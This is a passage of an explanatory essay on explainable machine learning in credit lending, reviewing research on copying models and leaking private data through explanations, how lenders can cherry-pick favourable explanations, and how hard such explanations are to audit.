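In one of the earliest copying experiments, Milli and colleagues trained new image classifiers on the outputs of hidden ones and counted the queries. A copy of a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only predictions. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered inputs made practically no difference.

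Oksuz and colleagues also cover studies that used data closer to a lender's. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used 1,000 counterfactual queries to copy a model that predicts income from census data, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal recovered decision trees exactly. By contrast, an attack on a photo classifier needed 2.5 million gradient queries, though it would have needed eight times as many queries with predictions alone.

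No single applicant can make 1,000 queries. A competitor could collect letters from 1,000 refused applicants, but these would probably reveal less than queries chosen for the purpose. The figures also overstate what explanations contribute if the attack also uses a better search strategy. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same attack with and without the explanation, which many studies do not do.

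### The people in the training data

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether an attacker can use an explanation to tell if someone's record was in the training data. Half of the records given to the attacker came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker looked at how much the entries of the gradient varied. These entries tend to vary less for training records because training pushes the model's decision boundary away from them.

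The attack beat guessing on a model of shopping histories with 600 inputs and a model of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had largely memorised their training data. The hospital model was right on 98% of the records it had seen and 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census data, where the model was right on 85% of both training records and new ones. A credit model with a few dozen inputs and little memorisation is more like the census model, so privacy is a weaker reason to keep its weights secret.

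In a smaller experiment on the shopping and hospital data, attacks on LIME explanations also did no better than guessing. The shopping result is weak evidence, because the gradient attack failed there too at that scale. The gradient attack still worked on the hospital data, so that result is better evidence. Shokri and colleagues do not count this entirely in LIME's favour. They suspect that LIME leaks less because it queries the model at artificial points unlike any real record, where the model's behaviour may have little to do with what it learned.

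The distance between a customer and their counterfactual can reveal whether the customer was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested an attack based on this distance on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. In the setting that leaked most, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it. If the two groups were the same size, about five in six of the people flagged would be in the training data. In several other settings, the attack's performance was close to guessing.

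Explanations that cite past records reveal the most. A bank that explained a refusal by showing the past borrowers whose records most influenced it would be disclosing those records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire training set from such explanations when the records had many inputs, and records from minorities were at particular risk.

### Other customers' inputs

An explanation can also expose the person it is about, even if their record never trained the model. The applicant's SHAP values were −10 for income and −16 for balance. Anyone who saw them and knew the weights and averages could work backwards:

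- income = 60 − 10/1 = 50, or $50,000
- balance = 12 − 16/2 = 4, or $4,000

Age has a weight of zero, so nobody could recover it this way.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact recovery is possible for linear regression with exact SHAP values. Luo, Jiang and Xiao attacked more complicated models on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker submits its own data to learn how inputs relate to SHAP values, then obtains another customer's explanation and estimates that customer's inputs. Inputs that matter more to the model are easier to recover. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model did not use those attributes, because other inputs were correlated with them.

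These attacks need a copy of the other person's explanation, which might come from a data breach or from a customer who posts a letter online. A company should therefore protect a letter containing SHAP values as carefully as the customer's application. Keeping the weights secret doesn't solve the problem, because Luo's attack works without access to them.

### What "reveals nothing further" means

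Yadav and colleagues promise that their system leaks nothing about the model beyond what its predictions and explanations already reveal. Their formal argument uses a *simulator*, a program that has the customer's inputs, the decision, the explanation and the public settings, but not the weights. The simulator can still produce something that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a real proof.

The promise is only that the proof reveals nothing beyond the decision and its explanation, which may already reveal a lot. If the bank explains its linear score by sending the gradient, the applicant has every weight before the proof arrives, so there is nothing left to protect. If 1,000 customers pool their letters, they can learn whatever those 1,000 decisions and explanations reveal together, even though the proofs add nothing.

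Adopting the system can also reveal more than the bank discloses now. Yadav and colleagues assume that the model's architecture is public, which a bank might otherwise keep secret. Their explanation gives the K largest LIME coefficients with their values, whereas the bank's current notice only names two inputs. Showing only K coefficients limits the disclosure somewhat. On a linear model with 20 inputs and K = 5, every customer would see roughly the same five largest coefficients, and the other fifteen would stay hidden. A bank that wanted to disclose less could ask for a different proof that shows only that the named inputs are in the right order.

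A proof lets the customer verify that the explanation is genuine. It also helps anyone trying to copy the model, because it guarantees that every explanation they collect describes the same committed model.

### What it costs to reveal less

**Limits on queries** are the simplest defence. The bank could explain only real applications, at most one per person each month. But customers can pool their letters or apply under several names, and Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attack with few queries can look like ordinary use. No limit helps if one exact counterfactual is enough for an attack. Strict limits would also hinder an honest auditor.

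**Noise** makes each answer less exact. Suppose the bank adds a random error of typically $2,000 to the balance it recommends. An applicant who needs $14,000 but is told to reach $13,000 would end up $1,000 short. If told to reach $16,000, the same applicant would save $2,000 more than necessary. If the bank draws a new error each time, somebody who asks 100 times about the same case can average the answers and reduce the error to about $200. Rounding up to the next $5,000 instead never recommends too little, and averaging doesn't help because repeated answers are identical, but this applicant would save $1,000 more than necessary.

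Experiments with noise have had mixed results. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, a combination of clipping, masking and noise cut leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, while reducing the explanations' usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. The second result is encouraging, but it comes from image models and does not cover copying.

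One way of **changing the training** is to add noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. This differentially private training protects the people in the training data, but not the company's weights or later customers' inputs, and Oksuz and colleagues cite tests in which practical settings substantially damaged both predictions and explanations. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, instead train a model to spread its SHAP values more evenly over the inputs. They report much less leakage on household energy data, with accuracy still high. But a lender has to name a few principal reasons, which is harder when every input contributes a little.

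Zhong and colleagues propose **narrower explanations** for models that are lists of rules, where an applicant who matches any rule is refused. The company adds conditions to the rule it discloses, choosing ones that are true of the applicant but of few other people. If the rule is "balance under $5,000", the company might write "balance under $5,000 and age under 35". Everyone who fits that description would be refused. On two of three credit datasets, these explanations usually made the model harder to copy than disclosing the full rule did, and sometimes nearly as hard as giving no explanation. But an applicant could easily conclude, wrongly, that turning 35 would help. An American lender could hardly send such a letter, since its reasons must describe factors it actually considered.

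Adding noise, changing the training and narrowing the explanations all alter the explanation or the model, which complicates any later check. If a bank adds noise, the stated method must include it, and the proof must show that the bank drew it at random. Otherwise the bank could pick whichever version of the explanation suited it and attribute the difference to privacy protection.

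## How can a company choose a favourable explanation?

A bank that refuses a loan also chooses the model, the explanation method and the settings used to explain the refusal, and the applicant may use that explanation in a complaint or a lawsuit. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial context. If the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank has a reason to pick the settings that give the applicant the least to object to. In a cooperative context, everyone involved wants the same thing from an explanation. For example, an engineer who runs LIME to find a bug in their own company's model has every reason to pick the most revealing settings.

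### The argument from conflicting interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches are all reasonable ways to explain a decision, but they often give different answers. A company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and nobody can prove the choice wrong because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

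The company can adjust the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues computed SHAP values for the same person twice, once with that person's own group as the reference data and once with everybody. Changing the reference data moved almost the whole contribution from one input to the other.

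The argument is strongest for complicated models. On the bank's simple score, LIME finds much the same coefficients at any neighbourhood width, so the bank gains little by changing the width. The bank could still choose between two reference groups that lead to different top reasons, as the CFPB commentary allows.

The argument also assumes that the company chooses the explanation method. There is no single correct way to spread the cost of a lorry over its working life, but accounting rules still stop a firm from switching methods whenever it likes. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) recommends that governments agree on which explanation method companies should use in each situation, and that companies be made to disclose their methods and settings in the meantime. An agreed method would be no more correct than the alternatives, but the bank couldn't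 switch to another after seeing the result.

Bordt and colleagues instead advise anyone who can query the model to ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, who would learn more from comparing refusals than from reading the letters that explain them. But a refused applicant can't query the model and still needs to know what to change.

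Hiding discrimination is the best-known motive for choosing a favourable explanation, but Goethals and colleagues describe several others that a company could pursue with true explanations. A company could discourage unwanted loan applicants by telling them to double their income, while telling preferred applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate to learn Python and advertise a Python course beside the advice. A lender could recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable interest rate.

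### Which openings require a lie?

| Opening | In the loan case | Lie or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A different model for the explanation than for the decision | The bank refuses the loan with a model that uses postcodes and runs LIME on one that doesn't | A lie, because the letter claims to explain the refusal |
| A method run wrongly | LIME ranks postcode first, and an employee deletes it | A lie if deliberate, otherwise a mistake |
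| Settings or random seeds chosen after seeing the results | The bank runs LIME in ten ways and sends the list it likes best | A choice, unless the bank says that it fixed the settings beforehand |
| A model built or selected for how its explanations look | The bank keeps the model whose explanations look most harmless | A choice |

Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank could use a different model to generate explanations for particular customers only, or change the model after an audit.

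A company can choose a favourable explanation without writing anything false in its letters. Choosing a model for its explanations can even be well-intentioned. For example, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. A bank could also select among equally accurate models for the explanations it prefers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, in 93,510 comparisons, that models of different types can make equivalent predictions and still produce different explanations. Researchers have also shown on standard datasets that a company can deliberately shape explanations to make a biased model look harmless.

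Whether choosing a favourable explanation amounts to a lie depends on what else the company has told people. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model rejected. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are true, but Bob had said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, and by that rule he should have given her the one about gender.

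### How one setting can reverse the answer

Suppose a model's score depends on one input as f(x) = x³ − 3x, where x is measured from the applicant's own value and a higher score is better. The bank explains the score at x = 0 by fitting a straight line over the window from −a to a, with every point counting equally. The slope of the best line is

∫ x·f(x) dx / ∫ x² dx = (2a⁵/5 − 2a³) / (2a³/3) = 0.6a² − 3,

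where both integrals run from −a to a. The answer depends on how wide a window the bank chooses:

| Window | Slope | What the applicant would read | Share of the score's variation that the line captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | −2.85 | More of this input hurts | 99.9% |
| a = √5, about 2.24 | 0 | Nothing, since the input drops off the list | 0% |
| a = 3 | +2.4 | More of this input helps | 51% |

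The bank would have computed all three slopes correctly, on the right model. The score falls from 0 to −2 if the applicant raises the input by 1, but rises to 2 if they raise it by 2, and to 18 if they raise it by 3. The narrow window therefore describes small changes well, and the wide one gives a rough idea of large ones.

An honest setting suits the applicant's question. Someone who can change the input only slightly needs the narrow window. The same window would wrongly discourage someone who could raise the input by 3, even though its line fits almost perfectly. The bank should therefore tell the applicant how wide the window is as well as how well the line fits.

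In LIME, the width σ plays the same role as a, and its usual default is only a convention. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that when LIME is applied to a linear model, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's true slopes. But a poor choice of width can make an important input disappear from the explanation, even when the model is linear.

The number of bins can have the same effect as the width. The usual version of LIME for tables sorts each input into bins, such as quarters of the population, and records whether each neighbour falls into the same bin as the applicant. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains one linear model at one point, first with four bins per input and then with five. With five bins, all the coefficients are close to zero. This can happen because five bins, unlike four, include a middle one, and the neighbours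 above and below a point in that bin cancel out.

Honest users face a trade-off when choosing the width of the neighbourhood. When *OptiLIME* (2020) compared different widths on a toy dataset, a wider neighbourhood made LIME's results more stable from run to run, but the simple model then matched the real one less closely. A bank could have a good reason to widen the neighbourhood, such as not wanting to send two different letters about the same application.

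In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues argue that an applicant cannot take for granted that a bank would never use a score shaped like x³ − 3x. They illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. In their example, a person can get the favourable decision by working more hours and then lose it by working even more.

### Choosing after seeing the results

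Even with fixed settings, a bank can rerun LIME and get different random neighbours. With the window at 2.24 and 300 random neighbours, the slope in the example is typically about 0.1 above or below zero, so the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, determines whether the input appears to help or hurt.

A bank can generate an explanation repeatedly with different seeds and show the applicant only the run it prefers, even if that result is rare. Suppose one seed in ten produces a list without a certain embarrassing input. The bank has a 65% chance of finding such a list if it tries ten seeds, and a 90% chance if it tries 22.

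Counterfactuals give a company even more choice. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model on the German Credit dataset, which describes loan applicants by 20 inputs, and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Goethals and colleagues show the results of ten search methods for one person in an Australian dataset whom a model had refused credit. One method changed only the entry for a bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 inputs, including sex, and one found no counterfactual. By switching methods, a company could get any input it liked into the explanation.

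The company can also choose the rule for picking the best counterfactual after it has seen the candidates. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the candidates are:

- earn €28,000 and be a man
- earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31.

A rule that changes as few inputs as possible selects the first candidate, which changes two inputs while the second changes three. A rule that minimises distance after rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 selects the second, whose distance is 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are standard, so a lender who wants to avoid mentioning gender can look at the candidates, pick the second and then announce the distance rule.

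Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could notice such a choice. They simulated a company that avoided every counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status, and gave the auditor its full code, its model and its ten random seeds. When the company claimed to pick the closest counterfactual, the auditor reran the code and found that the reported ones were often not the closest. When the company claimed to pick the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked fine because many counterfactuals tied. The auditor had to check 100 cases to find eight in which the company had not followed its stated rule, whereas an applicant has only their own case and no access to the code.

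### How much standard methods disagree

How much a company gains by switching explanation methods depends on how much the methods differ in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six methods on the same decisions by the same models: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods. Their data included the German Credit dataset and records of 4,937 defendants with their COMPAS risk ratings.

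They compared the methods in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of inputs that two lists of top reasons have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it is in the same position in both lists. If two lists of four reasons share three inputs, two of them in the same position, feature agreement is 0.75 and rank agreement is 0.5. Rank correlation compares the order of all the inputs and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

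For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, perhaps because its 20 inputs can be ordered in many more ways than the seven in the COMPAS data. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, which fits the view that complicated models leave a company more room to choose. But some pairs of gradient methods gave consistently similar results, and on photographs divided into segments, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

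*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which summarises these results as median rank correlations below 0.5, objects that many of the comparisons are unfair. Two methods that use different baselines or vary the inputs differently compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. This is a good objection to the idea that one of the methods must be broken, but it doesn't help the applicant, because the bank decides which quantity to report. Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that their point is that the methods measure different things.

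In one example using census data, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while a counterfactual method ranked capital gains first. An American lender could change which inputs appear on a notice just by switching explanation methods.

### What if the company is honest?

Most lenders probably don't want to deceive anyone. Bordt and colleagues show that companies have a motive and plenty of opportunity to choose a favourable explanation, but they don't measure how many lenders do so. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that many companies will not have bad motives, and that some may choose explanations for the public good, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype.

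Companies also face penalties if caught, but penalties work mainly against lies. A company breaches the GDPR if it explains a different model from the one it used to make the decision. Fining a bank for choosing a wide LIME neighbourhood is much harder, and Goethals and colleagues think that picking among correct explanations may not be illegal. Bordt and colleagues add that authorities enforce the GDPR weakly. Günther and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027.

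Reputation may give a company a stronger reason to explain truthfully. Bordt and colleagues argue that people who expect to deal with each other again have an incentive to be truthful, since a falsehood would damage trust later. A bank sends thousands of refusals and wants to protect its reputation. But a misleading letter harms it only if someone finds out, and each applicant normally sees just one letter.

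Even a well-intentioned bank may not know which settings to use. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into disagreement between explanation methods. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

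An honest employee with two lists of reasons may well send the one that looks more sensible, such as a list headed by income rather than one headed by postcode. The bank could therefore send favourable explanations for years without anybody intending to mislead an applicant.

To show good faith, a bank can declare its method, settings and seeds before it sees an application. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring seeds in advance, and they want whole sectors such as banking to share one standard. They warn that even a perfectly reproducible explanation doesn't show that the company tried no others. For example, the bank could have tested fifty settings on last year's refusals and declared the one whose lists it liked best.

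## Can false explanations be caught by comparing answers from outside?

Two applicants may be able to catch a false explanation by comparing the bank's answers, but an applicant with a single letter has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the bank tells one applicant that it refused the loan because the balance was under $5,000, then lends to another whose balance is $4,500. A low balance was evidently not enough for a refusal, so the first applicant can ask what else counted. This *consistency check* tests whether two customers who fall under the same stated reason receive the same decision, and it doesn't require the model's weights.

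The check works only if it is clear which customers the reason covers. If the notice lists only "account balance, income", a loan to someone with a low balance does not contradict it, because the bank never stated how low is too low. LIME often has the same gap, since a company can report the coefficients without the region in which they hold. *Anchors*, which the inventors of LIME proposed in 2018, are easier to test. An anchor is a rule that defines a box of customers around the applicant, such as "balance under $5,000 and income under $60,000". Most people in the box should get the same decision as the applicant.

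### Two measures of agreement

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn the check into two measures. Let f(x) be the decision about customer x, e(x) the explanation x receives, and x′ another customer drawn at random.

- *Consistency* compares x with everyone who received the same explanation: Pr[f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)].
- *Sufficiency* compares x with everyone to whom x's explanation applies, even if they received a different one: Pr[f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′].

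Averaging either measure over all customers gives a score for the whole system. The paper's example is a program that classifies landscape photos and justifies "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency covers only the photos that received this explanation, while sufficiency covers every photo containing a zebra, including one that the program explained by a baobab tree.

In lending, the difference between consistency and sufficiency is large. Suppose 200 applicants have a balance under $5,000. The bank refuses 160 of them, giving low balance as the reason to 100 and low income to the other 60, and lends to the remaining 40. The balance explanation has a consistency of 1, since all 100 people who received it were refused. Its sufficiency is only 160/200, or 0.8, since 40 applicants with low balances got loans. Lenders normally explain only refusals, so even randomly chosen reasons would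 have a consistency of 1. An auditor therefore needs to measure sufficiency, which requires the records of people who got loans.

Perfect consistency proves little for SHAP too. Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP explanations are always perfectly consistent, because the sum of a person's contributions determines the model's output. Any other numbers with the right sum would be just as consistent. If the bank swapped the contributions of income and balance in every letter, the letters would be false but still perfectly consistent.

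To estimate either measure, an auditor takes each person in a sample, finds the others whom that person's explanation covers, and calculates the share of them with the same decision. The estimate is the average of these shares, counting zero for anyone whose explanation covers nobody else in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most ε if the sample contains at least (12/ε) × log(3/ε) people for every distinct explanation. For a typical error of 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives about 6,800 people per explanation.

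Their experiments needed far fewer people. They used decision trees as both model and explanation, so the true score was 1 and each leaf was one possible explanation. A small sample was enough for an accurate estimate when the tree had 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 people to bring the estimate up to 0.9.

The method fails when no two people receive the same explanation and no explanation applies to anyone but its recipient. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that there are two explanation systems that look identical on any finite sample, although one scores 1 on both measures and the other scores 0.5. Unrounded SHAP values come close to this case because they hardly ever repeat. On census data, their estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. When the researchers kept only the signs of the five largest contributions, the estimate rose to 0.89. A company could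 avoid this kind of check by making every letter slightly different.

### What one customer can never detect

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a dishonest company to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A person who is turned away can check only that they are wearing those shoes and that they were refused entry, and both are true.

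They prove that one customer with one explanation can never detect such a lie. For any refused applicant, half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden inputs would also refuse that applicant, because each such model has a counterpart that always makes the opposite decision. The company can explain one of the models that refuse the applicant instead of its own, and the explanation will fit both the applicant's data and the decision.

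An auditor can expose a false explanation by finding two people who are alike in every permitted input but receive different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an *incoherent pair*. Such a pair exists if and only if the model uses a forbidden input, so an auditor who tried every possible input would be certain to find out. An auditor who tries only some of them can prove that the company used a forbidden input, but cannot prove that it didn't.

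To measure how often such pairs occur, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden. They then took 50 people who were not in the training data and replaced each person's forbidden values with those of each of the other 49 in turn.

| Input swapped | Share of swaps that changed the decision | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
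|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 330 |
| Employment | 1.86% | about 250 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | about 200 |
| All four | 4.25% | about 110 |

The last column assumes that each pair has the same independent chance of exposing the model. When Le Merrer and Trédan instead put a random value into one of the four inputs, the decision changed in 8.09% of cases. But random values can produce odd profiles, which a company might recognise as a test.

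The rates are low partly because an input can affect the score without changing many decisions. In the version of the bank's model that subtracts 15 points for certain postcodes, the applicant with 58 points would have 43 if they lived in one of them, but the bank would refuse the loan either way. The postcode changes the decision only for someone who would otherwise score at least 78 but less than 93. An auditor could find a pair much sooner by starting with people the bank only just accepted, but would first have to know who they are.

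These experiments also rely on invented applicants. Two real customers rarely match in every permitted input and differ only in a forbidden one.

### Why narrow explanations need more records

An explanation that covers a whole region of customers is easier to test, because the other customers in the region only have to be similar to the applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* how many records an auditor needs for this test if they cannot submit invented applications. The auditor receives the inputs, decision and explanation for each customer in a random sample. Each explanation consists of a region around the customer and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradient explanations have it implicitly. The results don't cover SHAP values, which don't have this form.

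The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for at least that share of the people in its region. The auditor then estimates what share of all customers received a bad explanation. The estimate may be off by up to ε₂, and explanations with a disagreement rate between (1 − ε₁)γ and (1 + ε₁)γ can count as either good or bad.

The number of records depends mainly on λ, the share of customers in the smallest region:

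- **Enough records:** an auditor succeeds with a number of the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), ignoring logarithmic factors.
- **Too few records:** let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. With fewer than about 1/(ε λ^(1−cε)) records, where c is a constant, every auditing method has some model and some set of explanations for which it gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time.

For small ε, both numbers grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region roughly doubles the records needed. This is because an auditor can test an explanation only on people inside its region, and a small region rarely contains anyone from the sample.

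The share of customers inside a region falls quickly as a model uses more inputs. Suppose that each input is independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that the region is a box reaching 0.2 on either side of a customer near the middle. The box covers 40% of each input's range, so with 14 inputs it contains 0.4¹⁴ of all customers, or about 2.7 in a million. An auditor would need about 1.1 million records for a 95% chance of finding at least one other customer in it.

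Testing the rule on one person reveals little, because a rule that is wrong for 30% of the people in the box would still probably be right for that person. About 185 people are enough to measure the rule's accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical bound.

| Inputs | Share of customers in the box | Records for a 95% chance of one other person | Records for 185 people on average |
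|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 18 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1% | 290 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,500 | 29,000 | 1.8 million |
| 14 | 1 in 370,000 | 1.1 million | 69 million |
| 20 | 1 in 91 million | 270 million | 17 billion |

With 14 inputs, even SCHUFA's data on about 68 million people would be slightly too little to test one customer's box this way. Pooling weak evidence from many boxes could help, but the lower bound already accounts for such pooling.

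Explanations can be much easier to check on real data. Incomes, balances and ages are correlated, so people cluster, and a rule doesn't have to restrict every input. In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, from census data with 14 inputs, an anchor with three conditions covered 1,690 people in the test data. The model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them, which gives a sufficiency of 0.98. A looser anchor for the same person covered 7,438 people and had a sufficiency of 0.95. An auditor with the records could check either rule in seconds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few inputs, and their lower bound shows only that hard cases exist.

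An honest company may still have to use small regions, because a simple rule often fits a complicated model only very close to the customer. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which customers lie on three concentric spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. If an explanation fits a linear rule inside a ball around a customer on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all customers, where d is the number of inputs. With 14 inputs, that is about one customer in 1.6 million, so hardly anybody could check the explanation.

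A dishonest company can shrink the region on purpose by adding conditions to the rule, a technique Zhong and colleagues propose for protecting a model from copying. Each added condition leaves fewer people whose loan decisions could contradict the rule.

Even with the model's weights, an auditor would still need data about the bank's customers. To check anchors, the auditor must know the average decision in the region around each customer. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate such averages in *Learning Conditional Averages*. They prove that this can require a great many records, or even be impossible, when the regions are small and separate. This is true even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the average also depends on which customers are in each region.

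### How much honest explanations help

Auditing works much better if the auditor can choose the questions and trust the answers. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) imagine an auditor who sends invented customers to a company and receives a decision and a truthful explanation for each. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular input, such as sex or postcode. The model is sensitive to an input if changing that input alone changes at least one decision.

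Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of customers who differ only in that input. If 1% of such pairs receive different decisions, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one.

One exactly closest counterfactual is enough to reveal the ratio of a linear model's weights, and any input it leaves unchanged has a weight of zero. For example, the bank's nearest passing point left the applicant's age at 32, so age doesn't affect the decision.

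Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor covers only points whose decisions the auditor could already work out, and the auditor needs on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries, about as many as for learning a linear model without explanations. Here ε is the share of pairs with different decisions that the auditor wants to be able to detect. With more typical anchors on census data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries as without anchors.

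For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the input on that path and, if it isn't there, changes an answer to explore another branch. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes. On average it took far fewer:

| Data and input tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
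|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex (deeper tree) | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these results assume honest answers, and the one-query result is the easiest to defeat. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 15 points for the applicant's postcode, giving a score of 43. The bank could answer with an income of $57,000 and a balance of $18,000, which would score 78. The auditor would see that the postcode had stayed the same and wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect the score. A second query would only confirm that the suggested point passes. To expose the lie, the auditor would have to find a closer passing point, which is computationally hard for some types of model.

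In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues consider a company that gives true decisions but false anchors. An auditor can test an anchor by sampling points inside it, but detecting an error of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Random testing without explanations takes only about 1/Δ pairs to detect sensitivity of the same size, so they recommend ignoring the explanations if the company is likely to lie. If the company takes both decisions and explanations from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this.

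Even honest explanations may reveal little if the auditor doesn't know what type of model produced them. Günther and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model could be any differentiable function, no finite number of honest gradient explanations rules out anything about how it treats new customers beyond what its predictions already rule out. The model can match each explanation in a tiny area around one customer and do anything elsewhere. The same holds for SHAP values if the model may be an arbitrarily deep decision tree. These results concern what an auditor can exclude with certainty, so a large number of explanations might still make some models less probable.

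A company that commits itself to a simple type of model is therefore easier to catch. Hinns and colleagues give an example in which a bank claims to use a linear model but actually approves women who earn more than $50,000 and men who earn less. Four customers are enough to refute the claim: a woman and a man who each earn $60,000, and a woman and a man who each earn $40,000. The bank approves the richer woman and the poorer man and refuses the other two. In any linear model, the two approved customers' scores would add up to the same total as the two refused customers' scores, because each pair contains one woman, one man and the same two incomes. But both approved scores are above the pass mark and both refused scores are below it, so the totals cannot be equal.

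### Who could gather the records?

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that an auditor may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. An individual customer is in the weakest position. Yadav and colleagues object in *ExpProof* that consistency checks put the whole burden of proof on the customer, who cannot realistically collect explanations and decisions for many different applications.

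Consumer groups can catch some false explanations by collecting letters from many people. If a bank claims that it refuses everyone with a balance under $5,000, a single loan to such a person proves the claim false. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that consumer groups are never in a position to audit explanations, which is too strong if it means that they can't catch a lie. However, a group does need a large random sample to establish that most explanations are true. If the bank claims only that it refuses 95% of people with low balances, one such loan doesn't disprove it, and the letters that people volunteer are a poor basis for estimating the percentage. Refused applicants have more reason to complain, and the group also needs records from those who got loans.

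A group comparing letters can't tell much from the general look of counterfactual explanations either. Hinns and colleagues compared explanations that avoided sensitive inputs with unrestricted ones, using 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search. In 25 of the 100 paired runs, the explanations that avoided sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor looking for suspiciously long explanations would have missed them.

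Regulators could demand complete records, including those of approved customers. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted in CK's case would have been a small set of such records. Outside auditors often get less. *Access Denied* (2025) found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often had only a sample of inputs and outputs, and very rarely had access to the model itself.

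Even a complete set of records may include too few people to test a narrow explanation. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would have about ten people in the ten-input box from the example above, and probably nobody but the applicant in the 14-input box. A regulator that could also query the model could test any explanation, however narrow, by filling its box with 185 invented customers. The result would describe invented customers rather than real ones, and it would be only as reliable as the company's answers.

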